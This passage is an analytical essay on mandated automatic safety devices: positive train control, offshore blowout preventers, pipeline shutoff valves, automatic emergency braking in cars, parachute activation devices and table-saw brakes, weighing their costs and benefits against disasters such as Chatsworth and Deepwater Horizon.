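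Operators have had almost no practice with failed shutdowns outside simulators. In ten years of incident reports, the reviewers found only one case in which a crew had used the emergency procedures for them. In 1991, the Nine Mile Point 2 plant in New York lost the instruments that show the position of the control rods. The rods had gone in, but the operators could not confirm it. While following the procedures, they did not anticipate that lowering the pressure would let pumps push cold water into the reactor. The procedures warned that adding water could cause a power surge, which might have damaged the core if the rods had been out.

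In a sample of 33 plants, the owners' estimates of the chance that operators would fail to start the boron injection ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2. The NRC doubted that the plants could differ so much, since their designs, procedures and training were similar. In its calculation, the staff assumed that the automatic system would fail once in 100 demands, which is 100 times the owners' lowest estimate for operators and one-fiftieth of their highest.

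## From optional to mandatory: trains, offshore wells and pipelines

When the NRC weighed the cost of automatic boron injection, no failed shutdown had hurt anyone, and its staff could largely follow their calculation. Governments have often decided differently after a disaster. American railroads, offshore drillers and pipeline companies could buy protective devices, but the law did not require them when accidents in 2008 and 2010 killed train passengers, rig workers and residents of a suburb. The government then required some of these devices, although it could not always show that they were worth their cost or would have prevented the accident.

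### Positive train control

*Positive train control* (PTC) brakes a train automatically when the driver fails to. Equipment on the locomotive finds the train's position by satellite or from devices on the track, receives the current limits on where and how fast the train may go, and slows or stops the train if it is about to exceed them. US law requires the system to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, unauthorised entry into work zones, and movement through a switch left in the wrong position. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Commuter Rail* (2024), railroads had to install more than 20 major components to achieve this, many of them new.

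The brakes have to come on early enough to stop the train before the signal. A train moving at 20 metres a second needs 400 metres to stop if it slows at 0.5 metres per second squared. On slippery rails the deceleration might fall to 0.4, so a cautious designer starts the braking 500 metres before the signal. A driver who would have braked safely at 450 metres on a dry day then gets a spurious trip. Cautious braking also keeps trains further apart. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010), the rule that put the mandate into effect, acknowledges that PTC might at first reduce the number of trains a line can carry.

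American railroads have used simpler automatic brakes since the 1920s, but the equipment was expensive, and regulators let them remove much of it as passenger traffic declined after the Second World War. After a collision in Connecticut killed four people in 1969, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) in 1970 to study automatic train control. The FRA told Congress in 1994 and 2004 that the safety benefits were too small to justify a mandate. Instead it paid for trials and made voluntary installation easier, hoping that railroads would buy the system partly to run trains more efficiently. Most of the trials succeeded technically, but the railroads still judged a nationwide system too expensive.

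On 12 September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Metrolink Train 111 with Union Pacific Train LOF65-12*, the driver had been sending text messages, and positive train control (PTC) would have stopped the train short of the signal. He sent one message less than 25 seconds before the crash, according to ABC News' *Train Operator Sent 29 Texts on Crash Day*. An attentive driver could easily have stopped, so comparing the time available with normal human response times would not have revealed this danger.

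The president signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act 34 days after the collision. The act required PTC by the end of 2015 on main lines with regular passenger trains, and on busy freight lines that carry chemicals poisonous to inhale. The Federal Railroad Administration then had to estimate the costs and benefits of a mandate it had no power to reject. The agency used two discount rates, which give less weight to costs and benefits in later years.

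| Over 20 years | 7% discount rate | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Development and equipment | $4.07 billion | $4.80 billion |
| Maintenance | $5.48 billion | $8.41 billion |
| **Total cost** | **$9.55 billion** | **$13.21 billion** |
| Deaths prevented | $0.18 billion | $0.27 billion |
| Injuries prevented | $0.13 billion | $0.20 billion |
| Property damage, delays and other losses prevented | $0.13 billion | $0.20 billion |
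| **Total safety benefit** | **$0.44 billion** | **$0.67 billion** |
| Cost as a multiple of benefit | 22 | 20 |

The agency conceded that the costs "would far exceed the benefits". It valued each death prevented at $6 million, but PTC would break even only if that value were about $300 million. Even on the agency's lowest cost estimate, the cost was 15 times the benefit, more than the factor of ten that Britain's Health and Safety Executive had once suggested for high risks.

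Business benefits might have covered the costs that the safety benefit did not. The agency thought PTC could help railroads pace their trains and save 5 percent of their fuel, worth $175 million a year. Together with the safety benefit, that would cover about a quarter of the annual cost of $870 million. The rest would have to come mostly from more punctual freight trains, which might attract goods from the roads, where accidents are more common. If all this happened, the benefits would exceed the costs after 18 years at the lower discount rate and 24 at the higher one. But at least two large railroads had already tried and failed to build the precise dispatching systems this required, and railroads might have made some of the savings more cheaply without PTC.

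Railroads could not meet the 2015 deadline, so Congress moved it to the end of 2018, with extensions to 2020 for railroads that had made enough progress. Reyes (2018), in *Oversight of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States*, described a shortage of suppliers, immature software and the difficulty of making one railroad's locomotives work with another's system. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced two days before the final deadline that PTC was operating on all 57,536 required route miles. The government had provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans.

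Reyes, the agency's chief counsel, put the industry's spending at more than $14 billion, nearly three times the 2010 estimate for development and equipment. Discounting and inflation explain only part of the difference. The $14 billion came from the railroads' trade association, which had an interest in a high number. Reyes also estimated upkeep at 15 to 20 percent of capital costs, or at least $2.1 billion a year. GAO found a lighter burden on commuter railroads, which spent a median of about 4 percent of their operating costs on running and maintaining PTC in 2022. But only 17 of the 29 agencies gave complete estimates, and the survey left out freight railroads, which own most of the track.

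The benefits in service are harder to establish. The Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy* cites an NTSB count of 154 accidents, causing 305 deaths, that PTC could have prevented up to January 2021. That is about six deaths a year, twice the number implied by the 2010 estimate. Even if the entire estimated safety benefit were doubled, the cost would still be about ten times as large.

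*Rail Safety and Opportunities for Progress* (Rush and Moscoso, 2026) reports that the train accident rate has fallen 31 percent since 2005, but most of that period came before PTC was complete. The Transportation Research Board's research project *Impact of Positive Train Control* lists the system's safety benefits among the topics that still need study. Researchers working for the Federal Railroad Administration have developed ways to measure the disruption when PTC stops or slows trains unnecessarily.

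### Britain's cheaper system

Britain considered a similar system and chose a less complete one. After a collision at Clapham Junction killed 35 people in 1988, the official inquiry recommended *automatic train protection* (ATP), which supervises a train's speed continuously. ATP would probably not have prevented that collision, because a wiring fault had made a signal show the wrong colour. British Rail tried ATP on two lines, but in the mid-1990s the government accepted that a national system would cost too much for the number of lives it would save.

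Engineers then developed the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which uses transmitters on the track at selected signals, mainly those protecting junctions. One transmitter applies the brakes of any train that passes the signal at red. Another, some distance before the signal, brakes any train approaching too fast when the signal is red. TPWS does not check the train's speed between these points.

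Suppose the track is clear for 180 metres beyond a red signal and trains brake at 1.2 metres per second squared. The transmitter at the signal can stop a train in time if its speed is no more than about 75 km/h. At 108 km/h the train needs 375 metres to stop, so the earlier transmitter has to trigger the brakes. A very fast train may overrun the safe distance even if both transmitters work.

The *Railway Safety Regulations 1999* required TPWS, which gives partial protection, or something better by the start of 2004. Ministers made the regulations in August 1999, after a collision at Southall had killed seven people in 1997 but two months before a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London and caused a collision that killed 31.

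An invented example shows why a partial system can be attractive. If TPWS prevented 70 percent of the deaths that ATP would, at a quarter of the cost, each further death prevented by moving to ATP would cost seven times as much as each death prevented by TPWS. A government that knew this might still pay for ATP.

The US regulator could not make this choice. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* points out that the statute defines PTC by the accidents it must prevent. Transmitters at signals cannot prevent all of them. At Graniteville, South Carolina, in 2005, a train ran through a wrongly set switch and struck a parked train, and nine people died after inhaling chlorine. TPWS would not have helped because the line had no signals. The Federal Railroad Administration could only exempt some passenger track and relax the requirements on about 3,500 miles of low-risk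 freight lines. The freight changes saved about $142 million, or 1.5 percent of the total cost.

### Offshore wells

A *blowout preventer* is a stack of large valves on top of a well. For a deepwater rig, it sits on the seabed. If oil and gas start to escape, the last resort is a *blind shear ram*, a pair of blades that cuts the drill pipe and seals the well. A rig can have several ways of triggering the blades.

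| Trigger | What starts it | Actuation |
|---|---|---|
| Control panel on the rig | A crew member presses a button | Manual |
| Acoustic trigger | Someone sends a coded sound signal through the water | Manual |
| Underwater robot | A pilot steers the robot to the preventer | Manual |
| Deadman | The preventer loses both hydraulic supply and control signals from the rig | Automatic |
| Autoshear | The upper section of the preventer, connected to the rig, comes loose | Automatic |

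The acoustic trigger is a remote kill switch that a crew can operate from a boat after abandoning a burning rig. Someone has to decide to use it, although news reports in 2010 often described it as an automatic safeguard.

The deadman activates without a human decision, but it responds to loss of contact with the rig rather than to escaping oil, so it may act only after an explosion has cut the lines. This can still protect the sea and the coast, but it is too late to save workers killed in the explosion. The deadman also requires two conditions to be met, which, as with two sensors that must agree, reduces spurious trips but makes it more likely not to act when needed.

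In 2000 the US offshore regulator, then called the Minerals Management Service, considered requiring a backup such as an acoustic trigger. Drilling companies questioned the cost and argued that the noise of a blowout might drown out the signal. A report for the agency advised against acoustic systems in 2003 because of their cost, and the agency left them optional. In Norway, nearly every offshore rig had carried an acoustic trigger since 1993, because the regulator in effect required a separate way to close the well.

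The Deepwater Horizon, which was drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, had a deadman and an autoshear but no acoustic trigger. On 20 April 2010 gas from the well exploded on the rig and killed 11 workers. A crew member pressed the emergency disconnect button after the explosions, but the well stayed open. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2016) puts the spill at 134 million gallons. BP agreed to pay over $8 billion for natural resource damage and restoration, and state and local governments settled their economic claims for another $5.9 billion.

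Investigators disagree about when the blades closed. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that the deadman had closed them on the night of the explosion, despite wiring faults and a drained battery. DNV, a testing company that examined the preventer for the government, thought they had closed two days later, when an underwater robot set off the autoshear. But both found that the drill pipe had bent and lay partly outside the blades, which could not cut it completely. An acoustic trigger would have been a fourth or fifth way to activate the same blades, so its absence probably did not cause the spill. Activating the blades earlier might have helped if the pipe had still been straight, but the Board thought it had already bent by then.

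Many commentators nevertheless blamed the spill on a refusal to spend $500,000 on an acoustic trigger. The figure comes from an April 2010 *Wall Street Journal* report, which attributed it to unnamed industry officials. It is a plausible price for the equipment, but it does not appear to include testing, maintenance, downtime for installation, or spurious trips that cut the pipe, so it is not an established cost of the mandate. Still, the settlements came to at least $13.9 billion, so a $500,000 device would pay for itself if it prevented one such spill in 28,000 installations. At $10 million per rig, it would have to prevent one in 1,390. The argument for the device therefore depends much more on whether it would work than on its exact price.

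In October 2010 the government required deadman and autoshear systems on rigs that hold their position with thrusters instead of anchors. The Deepwater Horizon was such a rig and already had both systems, so this requirement alone would not have prevented the spill. The acoustic trigger remained optional. The 2016 rule extended the automatic systems to anchored rigs and required companies that chose an acoustic trigger to show that it would work in the well's conditions. It also required equipment that positions the pipe within the blades, which addressed the failure on the Deepwater Horizon, but gave companies until May 2023 to comply.

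The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement considered the 2016 rule worth its cost. It estimated that over ten years, the time saved by testing preventers less often during certain well operations would be worth more to industry than the rule would cost it, excluding costs the agency treated as part of the baseline. But if less frequent testing was safe, the agency could have allowed it without the new requirements. Combining the two changes let the savings from one offset the cost of the other, as with the package of reactor improvements in 1983. The agency also expected fewer spills, which may well justify the new equipment, but comparing industry's costs with its savings doesn't show whether they do.

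The agency also noted that companies had lost control of wells eight times in 2013 and seven times in 2014, about the same rate as before the disaster. This does not show that the 2010 requirements failed, because chance could hide a moderate improvement in numbers this small, and a deadman is meant to limit the spill after a company loses control of a well, not to prevent the loss.

In 2019 the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement revised or added to 71 of the 342 provisions. Its *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2019) removed some detailed requirements for monitoring wells from shore and let independent firms certify equipment even if the agency had not approved those firms. The agency, under orders to encourage drilling and cut unnecessary burdens, itself compared the changes with 424 recommendations from 26 reports on the disaster and found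 no contradiction. A revision in August 2023 restored some stricter requirements, including that the preventer be able to close and seal the well at all times within the well's design limits.

### Gas pipelines

Gas companies install valves along a pipeline to isolate damaged sections. A worker may have to drive to an ordinary valve and close it by hand. An operator can close a remotely controlled valve from a control room, while an automatic valve closes by itself when its sensor detects a sudden fall in pressure. But pressure can also fall when many customers turn on their heating, and a valve that closes by mistake may leave thousands of homes cold until workers can safely relight the appliances.

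PG&E, a California gas company, had considered both types before one of its pipelines burst. A 2006 internal memorandum argued that most of the damage from a rupture occurs in the first 30 seconds, so closing a valve sooner would do little good. In September 2010 the pipeline exploded under San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, killing eight people and injuring 51. The fire destroyed or damaged more than 100 homes. Judge Ginsburg recounts in *GPA Midstream Association v. United States Department of Transportation* (2023) that it took 95 minutes to stop the gas.

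PG&E's argument was partly right, since no valve could have closed in time to prevent the first fireball. But gas kept feeding the fire for an hour and a half afterwards. The NTSB found that automatic or remotely controlled valves could have reduced the property damage, and recommended that the government require them in densely populated areas.

In the Pipeline Safety, Regulatory Certainty, and Job Creation Act of 2011, Congress responded by telling the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) to require automatic or remotely controlled valves, or equivalent technology, within two years "if appropriate". This applied only to new or entirely replaced transmission lines, the large pipelines that carry gas or oil over long distances. Congress thus required a means of shutdown but did not require it to be automatic, and it avoided the cost of retrofitting existing lines.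 The pipe at San Bruno dated from 1956, so such a rule would not have required better valves there until PG&E replaced the pipe.

PHMSA issued its rule in 2022, about eight years late. For most new or replaced pipelines at least six inches in diameter, operators must close the valves within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture. This limit is much shorter than the 95 minutes at San Bruno, but it excludes the time taken to identify the rupture. An operator that takes 40 minutes to identify one could still let the gas flow for 70 minutes. An automatic valve removes this delay if it correctly detects the fall in pressure.

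The agency estimated the costs but not the benefits, because it had no detailed projection of the accidents that valves would make less harmful. It relied on a study by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government research centre, which modelled the damage that faster closure could avoid in particular scenarios. The study shows that the valves can be valuable after a rupture, but not how often they would be needed.

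### The court's decision on gathering lines

PHMSA's rule also covered some *gathering lines*, which collect gas or crude oil from wells and mostly run through the countryside. For gas, the regulations classify these lines partly by *hoop stress*, which measures how hard the contents stretch the pipe wall. It equals D × P/(2t), where D is the pipe's diameter, P is the pressure inside and t is the wall's thickness. A Type A line operates at 20 percent or more of the stress at which the pipe may permanently stretch.

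Suppose a 12-inch pipe has a quarter-inch wall and can withstand a stress of 42,000 pounds per square inch before it stretches. At a pressure of 400 pounds per square inch, the hoop stress is 9,600, or 23 percent of the limit, which makes the pipe a Type A line. At 300, it is 17 percent, which makes the pipe a Type B line. PHMSA applied the valve rule to Type A lines because it thought their ruptures posed a risk similar to that of transmission line ruptures.

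Two industry associations challenged this part of the rule, and a federal appeals court struck it down in May 2023. US pipeline law requires PHMSA to publish the costs and benefits of a proposed standard, submit them to expert committees and adopt the standard only if the benefits justify the costs. PHMSA's 2020 proposal had not mentioned gathering lines, and the committees had recommended leaving them for a later rule. The agency included them anyway, assuming that its data for transmission lines also applied to them. The court found that PHMSA had the power to regulate gathering lines but had neither followed the required procedure nor shown that the benefits would justify the costs.

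The valve requirement for transmission lines remained in force. The associations did not dispute the agency's analysis of those lines, so the decision does not settle whether unquantified benefits would have been enough to justify the requirement there. According to a Federal Register notice, in August 2023 PHMSA corrected its regulations to reflect the court's decision, and the associations asked it to reconsider the correction later that month.

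The difference from PTC is mainly who made the decision. Congress can require a device that costs 20 times its measured benefit, and the Federal Railroad Administration then has to carry out the law. But an agency acting under a statute with a cost test has to produce evidence for each type of equipment it regulates.

### Undervalued before a disaster, or overweighted after it?

A mandate that fails a cost-benefit test may still be sensible if the test undervalues rare disasters. Agencies usually estimate future accidents from past ones, and a short record often contains no disasters. If a type of disaster happens once every 40 years on average, a 20-year record has a 61 percent chance (e⁻⁰·⁵) of containing none. At that rate, a spill with settlements of $13.9 billion would cost about $350 million a year on average, but an agency relying on a 20-year record would usually estimate the cost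 at zero. A disaster would show that the estimate was too low, and a stricter rule afterwards would be a reasonable response to new information.

This explanation fits offshore wells fairly well but does less to justify PTC. To cover the gap of about $830 million a year between its costs and its safety benefits, PTC would have to prevent about 138 more deaths a year than the agency assumed. A chlorine release in a city might kill far more people than the one at Graniteville, but even if it killed 5,000, PTC would have to prevent one such release about every 36 years to close the gap. The NTSB's count of 305 preventable deaths in half a century gives little reason to expect that, although the agency's estimate of the benefits left out some harder-to-measure costs of chemical accidents.

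The opposite explanation is that people give a disaster too much weight once it has happened, because vivid events come easily to mind and seem more likely to recur. Chatsworth is a good test, since the regulator had rejected a mandate four years earlier. Valued at $6 million each, the 25 deaths come to $150 million. Spread over a 20-year record, they add $7.5 million a year to the expected loss, less than 1 percent of the gap. A calculation that came out clearly against PTC before the collision should have come out against it afterwards. Several senators cited Chatsworth in the debate, and the law set a deadline so short that the Federal Railroad Administration expected it to raise costs.

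The timing also suggests that the PTC law was not simply a panicked reaction to Chatsworth. The House of Representatives had passed its version of the bill in October 2007, almost a year before the collision, and the NTSB had wanted automatic train control since 1970. The collision probably hastened a law that already had wide support. A disaster can similarly help a government adopt a rule that was already worthwhile but that industry had blocked.

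Legislators may also have had reasons that the calculation left out. Passengers cannot see the signal or apply the brakes, and people who live beside a railway did not agree to have chlorine carried past their homes. Congress could reasonably spend more to protect them than to protect people who knowingly accept a risk. The cost still matters, because PTC was expected to cost about $870 million and prevent about three deaths a year. At $9 million per death, the value the NRC now uses, spending the same money on other safety measures could prevent more than 90 deaths.

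On this evidence, Congress probably gave the Chatsworth crash too much weight, or placed a far higher value than usual on saving the lives of passengers and people living near the tracks. Regulators had probably underestimated the danger of a deepwater blowout, although that does not justify the acoustic trigger. The pipeline rule does not help us choose between the explanations, because PHMSA never estimated how much harm its valves would prevent.

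Agencies could make both errors less likely by calculating in advance how frequent or costly an accident would have to be for each optional device to pay for itself. After a disaster, they could check whether the new estimate crosses that threshold and whether the device would have worked. The first check would have counted against requiring PTC in 2008, and the second against requiring the acoustic trigger in 2010.

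## Devices that buyers can choose: car brakes, parachutes and table saws

People who buy a car, a parachute or a table saw can often choose an automatic safety device, and many do, whereas passengers on a commuter train cannot choose whether their train has automatic brakes. Where buyers have this choice, a mandate adds only the protection that they would not have chosen.

Suppose a device costs $300 and prevents an average of $500 in injury costs. If a million people buy the product each year and 90 percent of them already choose the device, a mandate adds 100,000 devices, for a net gain of $20 million. A regulator who counted all one million devices would claim a gain of $200 million. Even $20 million may be too high, because the buyers who decline the device may be those who need it least, such as people who use a saw twice a year.

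### When to override the buyer's choice

Buyers may turn down a worthwhile device because much of its benefit goes to other people. If a $300 device saves its owner $200 and strangers $300, the owner has no financial reason to buy it. Brakes that react to pedestrians, for example, protect people outside the car. A saw brake mainly protects the saw's user, although insurers and employers pay part of the cost of an injury.

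Buyers may also know too little to judge a safety device. They cannot test a car's emergency brakes at 80 km/h in a showroom, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, runs a programme that tests new cars and publishes the results. These ratings help, but they do not bring every vehicle up to standard. According to the agency's 2024 braking rule, reproduced in the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Petition for Review* (2025), about 65 percent of new vehicles met the programme's tests for braking behind another vehicle. Two earlier safety features, electronic stability control and rear-view systems, reached only about 70 percent of vehicles while they were part of the programme.

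Even well-informed buyers may underestimate their own risk. Someone who thinks an accident is half as likely as it really is will value a device at $250 when it is worth $500 to them, and will not buy it for $300. This is a weaker reason for a mandate unless the regulator has evidence that buyers are making this mistake, because a careful or occasional user may have good reasons not to buy.

A mandate can also make a device cheaper. If development costs $100 million and the parts for each unit cost $50, a manufacturer that sells 100,000 units has to charge $1,050 to break even. With 10 million units, the break-even price falls to $60.

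However, a mandate takes away a choice that mostly affects the buyer. It can raise the price so much that people keep an older, more dangerous product, and it can give a patent holder a monopoly. It may also lead to *risk compensation*, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to car safety rules by driving more dangerously, cancelling the benefit and shifting some deaths to pedestrians. Later researchers mostly found much smaller effects.

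Risk compensation has to be large to cancel the benefit of an effective device. If a device prevents a share e of accidents, users' behaviour would have to raise the number that would happen without the device by a fraction e/(1 − e) to offset the benefit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, estimates that automatic emergency braking halves the number of crashes in which a car hits the vehicle ahead. Drivers would have to behave carelessly enough to double the number of such crashes to cancel that benefit. The institute estimates that the brakes reduce pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 percent, so an increase of about a third would be enough to cancel the benefit there. Both estimates come from crashes on real roads, so they already include the effect of any carelessness that leads to the same kind of crash.

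### Automatic emergency braking

An automatic emergency braking (AEB) system uses cameras, radar or both to detect an imminent collision. It warns the driver, brakes if the driver does not, and brakes harder if the driver brakes too gently.

In March 2016, 20 manufacturers with more than 99 percent of the US market promised to make low-speed AEB standard on nearly all new light vehicles by September 2022. They largely kept the promise. About 90 percent of new light vehicles built in 2022 had AEB, and by the end of 2023 the 20 companies had fitted it to at least 95 percent of theirs, according to the Reuters report *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, published by Boursorama. A mandate that required only some form of AEB would now add very little.

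Congress nevertheless ordered a rule in 2021, and NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 in May 2024. The standard requires much more than the manufacturers had promised.

| | 2016 commitment | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds | Low speeds, up to about 40 km/h | Must operate between 10 and 145 km/h behind another vehicle; tests go up to 100 km/h |
| Test result | Car slows down | Car does not touch the target |
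| Pedestrians | Not covered | Covered up to 73 km/h, with tests in daylight and darkness |
| If a car falls short | A broken promise | Manufacturer may not sell the car |

The difference matters because most deaths and injuries happen at speeds above 40 km/h, and 77 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. It also explains why many new cars do not meet the standard even though nearly all have the device.

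Avoiding a collision at high speed is much harder. Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at v metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs v²/16 metres to stop, so it has to start braking v/16 seconds before it would otherwise hit.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Latest time to start braking |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 8 m | 0.7 seconds before impact |
| 80 km/h | 31 m | 1.4 seconds before impact |
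| 100 km/h | 48 m | 1.7 seconds before impact |

A driver who swerves at 5 metres per second squared needs about 0.9 seconds to move the car 2 metres sideways. At 40 km/h, the system can wait to brake until it is too late to swerve, when braking is almost certainly right. At 80 km/h, it has to brake while an attentive driver could still steer around the obstacle and may be about to. It therefore has to recognise the obstacle from four times as far away, with less evidence that the driver needs help. Engineers can reduce false braking by making the system wait longer, but then the car hits the obstacle.

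#### Costs and benefits

NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. Most of the cost was for better software, and about $72 million was for extra radar on the 5 percent of vehicles that lacked the necessary sensors. If Americans buy 15 million new light vehicles a year, the total comes to about $24 per vehicle. The agency valued the benefits at $6.2 billion with a 7 percent discount rate and $7.6 billion with 3 percent, or about 17 to 21 times the cost. For positive train control, the costs were roughly 20 times the benefits.

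Manufacturers complained that NHTSA had left out some costs, but on these figures the standard would still be worthwhile even if the true cost were ten times the estimate. False braking could be a more serious omission, since the $354 million estimate covers only software and sensors. The agency valued a life at $11.6 million, so false braking by each year's new vehicles would have to do as much harm as about 500 deaths to cancel the lower estimate of the net benefit.

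These figures also assume that manufacturers can meet the standard. If they had to withdraw some models instead, buyers might keep older cars without good brakes.

#### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

In 2024 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, asked NHTSA to allow contact with the target at up to 10 km/h. Carmakers also wanted the agency to pass cars that succeeded in only some of their attempts at each test, such as five out of seven. NHTSA refused both requests in its reply in the Federal Register (2024).

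The number of attempts greatly affects a car's chance of passing. A car that avoids the target 95 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of failing a single run, but only about a 0.4 percent chance of failing if five successes out of seven are enough. The easier test would make good systems less likely to fail by chance, but a car that avoids the target only 80 percent of the time would also pass it 85 percent of the time.

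NHTSA argued that the standard was achievable because one car it tested had met the requirements and others were improving quickly. It also relied on a 1972 court decision that lets it require technology that manufacturers have not yet fully developed. The Alliance replied that one car is weak evidence about the whole market, and that the insurers' institute had not tested any vehicle above 70 km/h.

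The Alliance sued in January 2025, claiming that the standard was practically impossible to meet with available technology. The court put the case on hold the following month at the government's request (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The case is still pending.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison explained that the technology had progressed less than expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. Despite the title, the 2029 deadline applies until the agency adopts a final rule. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal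 is formally published. Land Line's *NHTSA* quotes the agency's concern that manufacturers might be unable to certify, and therefore sell, some vehicles.

Chase (2026), in *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, objects that the industry has already had years to prepare and that about 90 percent of new cars have some form of AEB. Chase heads Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety groups and insurers. The 90 percent figure doesn't rebut NHTSA's point, because it measures how many cars have AEB, not how well the systems perform. But if no car sold during the two-year delay met the standard without a mandate, the delay would lead to about 720 additional deaths by the agency's estimate. The true number would be lower, since many models would comply early.

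The new tests support the industry's view of the timetable more than its claim that the standard is impossible to meet. They also suggest that NHTSA relied too heavily in 2024 on a single car that passed. A shorter delay, applied only to the high-speed and night-time tests, would have kept more of the benefit.

#### False braking

The evidence on false braking is mostly complaints. In May 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 reports of braking with no obstacle in the road, and Land Line reports that it remains open. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. Truckers have also described false braking set off by overpass shadows or by guardrails on bends. FMVSS 127 does not cover heavy trucks, and they behave differently from cars, so these cases are weak evidence of how often cars brake by mistake.

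Cars can also brake when they shouldn't. In 2022 NHTSA began investigating about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. Many of those drivers were using cruise control or other driver assistance, so automatic emergency braking was not necessarily the cause. Complaints are also not a reliable measure of how often false stops happen, because many drivers never report a brief one and others may mistake a justified stop for a false one.

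FMVSS 127 tests for false braking by having the car drive over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and between parked cars. A system could pass both tests and still brake for shadows. The standard also forbids a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, so drivers who find false braking dangerous can't easily disable it. NHTSA asked for data on false braking in its November proposal, and a count of false stops per million kilometres would be much more useful than further complaints.

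### Parachutes

A skydiver carries a main parachute and a reserve. An automatic activation device (AAD) opens the reserve if the jumper is too low and still falling too fast. It calculates altitude and speed from air pressure, as Skydive Cross Keys' *tandem skydiving safety statistics* outlines. To open the reserve, a small explosive charge drives a blade through the loop that holds its container shut, and a spring pushes out a small parachute that pulls out the reserve.

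At 2,500 feet, a jumper with no open parachute is about 13 seconds from the ground, according to Parachutist's *Malfunction, Malfunction, Malfunction*, a review of the skydiving deaths in 2017. A common setting for experienced jumpers activates the device, which opens the reserve parachute, at about 750 feet if they are falling faster than 78 miles an hour. At the same rate of fall, that leaves about four seconds, so the device activates almost as late as it can. Under an open parachute, a jumper normally descends too slowly to set it off. A steep diving turn can come close to the trigger speed, so manufacturers sell versions with a higher trigger speed for jumpers who land that way.

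US federal rules require an AAD for tandem jumps, in which an instructor carries a passenger. For solo jumps the device is optional, but the owner must maintain it if the parachute has one. The United States Parachute Association (USPA), the sport's governing body, also requires AADs for students but lets licensed jumpers choose. Britain's sporting rules require them for students too. Those rules have more legal weight than the USPA's because British clubs need the aviation regulator's permission to operate and must follow the sport's manual.

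The distinction between students and experienced jumpers is sensible. Students may freeze or lose track of their altitude, and tandem passengers have no control over the equipment. Experienced jumpers can judge the risk better, and most now choose to use the device. A mandate for them would probably save few lives, and it would not help jumpers who forget to switch the device on. Parachutist notes that some have died because they forgot.

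#### Whether deaths moved elsewhere

Skydiving deaths in the United States averaged more than 40 a year in the 1970s. Modern electronic AADs came onto the market in 1991 and spread over the following decades. By the end of 2021, there had been no deaths for six years among jumpers who opened no parachute, and none for seven years among those who opened one too low, according to USPA's *A Positive Direction*. USPA attributes this partly to AADs and partly to a move towards opening the main parachute higher. AVweb's *U.S. Skydiving Fatalities Reach Historic Low In 2024* reports nine deaths in 2024, the lowest number on record.

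Bill Booth, a parachute designer, is known for the rule that skydivers take more chances as their equipment becomes safer, which keeps the death rate constant. Many jumpers switched to smaller, faster parachutes as AADs spread, and some began making sharp turns close to the ground to gain speed for landing. Parachutist's *A Widespread Improvement* describes a jumper who died in 2023 after starting such a turn too low, although the parachute worked perfectly.

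Landing problems caused five of the ten deaths in 2021, or 50 percent, compared with 34 percent over the previous two decades. This increase does not by itself show risk compensation, because AADs raise the share of landing deaths by preventing other deaths, even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose 30 jumpers die in a year, 10 because they opened no parachute in time and 10 while landing. If AADs prevent all of the first 10 deaths and nothing else changes, the same 10 landing deaths make up 50 percent of the total instead of 33 percent.

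The number of landing deaths is therefore a better test. US skydiving deaths averaged roughly 20 a year from 2002 to 2021, and 34 percent of that is about seven landing deaths a year. There were five in 2021, and USPA's *A Record Low* lists only two in 2018. These numbers are too small to show a trend, but they give no sign that landing deaths replaced the deaths that AADs prevented.

Some jumpers may still have taken more risks because they had an AAD. But the device does not help a jumper who turns too low, so it gives no direct reason to land faster. Many jumpers might have bought faster parachutes even without an AAD. A proper test would compare the behavior of otherwise similar jumpers with and without the device. The record low in 2024 counts against Booth's strong version of the rule, since USPA's *How Safe is Skydiving?* estimates that members still made 3.47 million jumps in 2025.

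### Table saws

A table saw's spinning blade sticks up through a flat surface, and the user pushes wood into the blade by hand. If a hand moves towards the blade at 1 metre a second, it travels about 20 centimetres in the fifth of a second that a person needs to react. No warning could prevent the injury, so the device has to act by itself.

SawStop, an American company co-founded by the physicist and patent lawyer Stephen Gass, sells table saws that put a small electrical signal on the blade. Skin conducts electricity much better than dry wood, so the signal changes when a finger touches the blade. A spring then drives a block of aluminium into the teeth, which stops the blade within about 5 milliseconds, and the blade drops below the table. At a typical hand speed of 0.3 metres a second, the finger moves only about 1.5 millimetres in that time, so the user usually gets a small cut instead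 of losing the finger.

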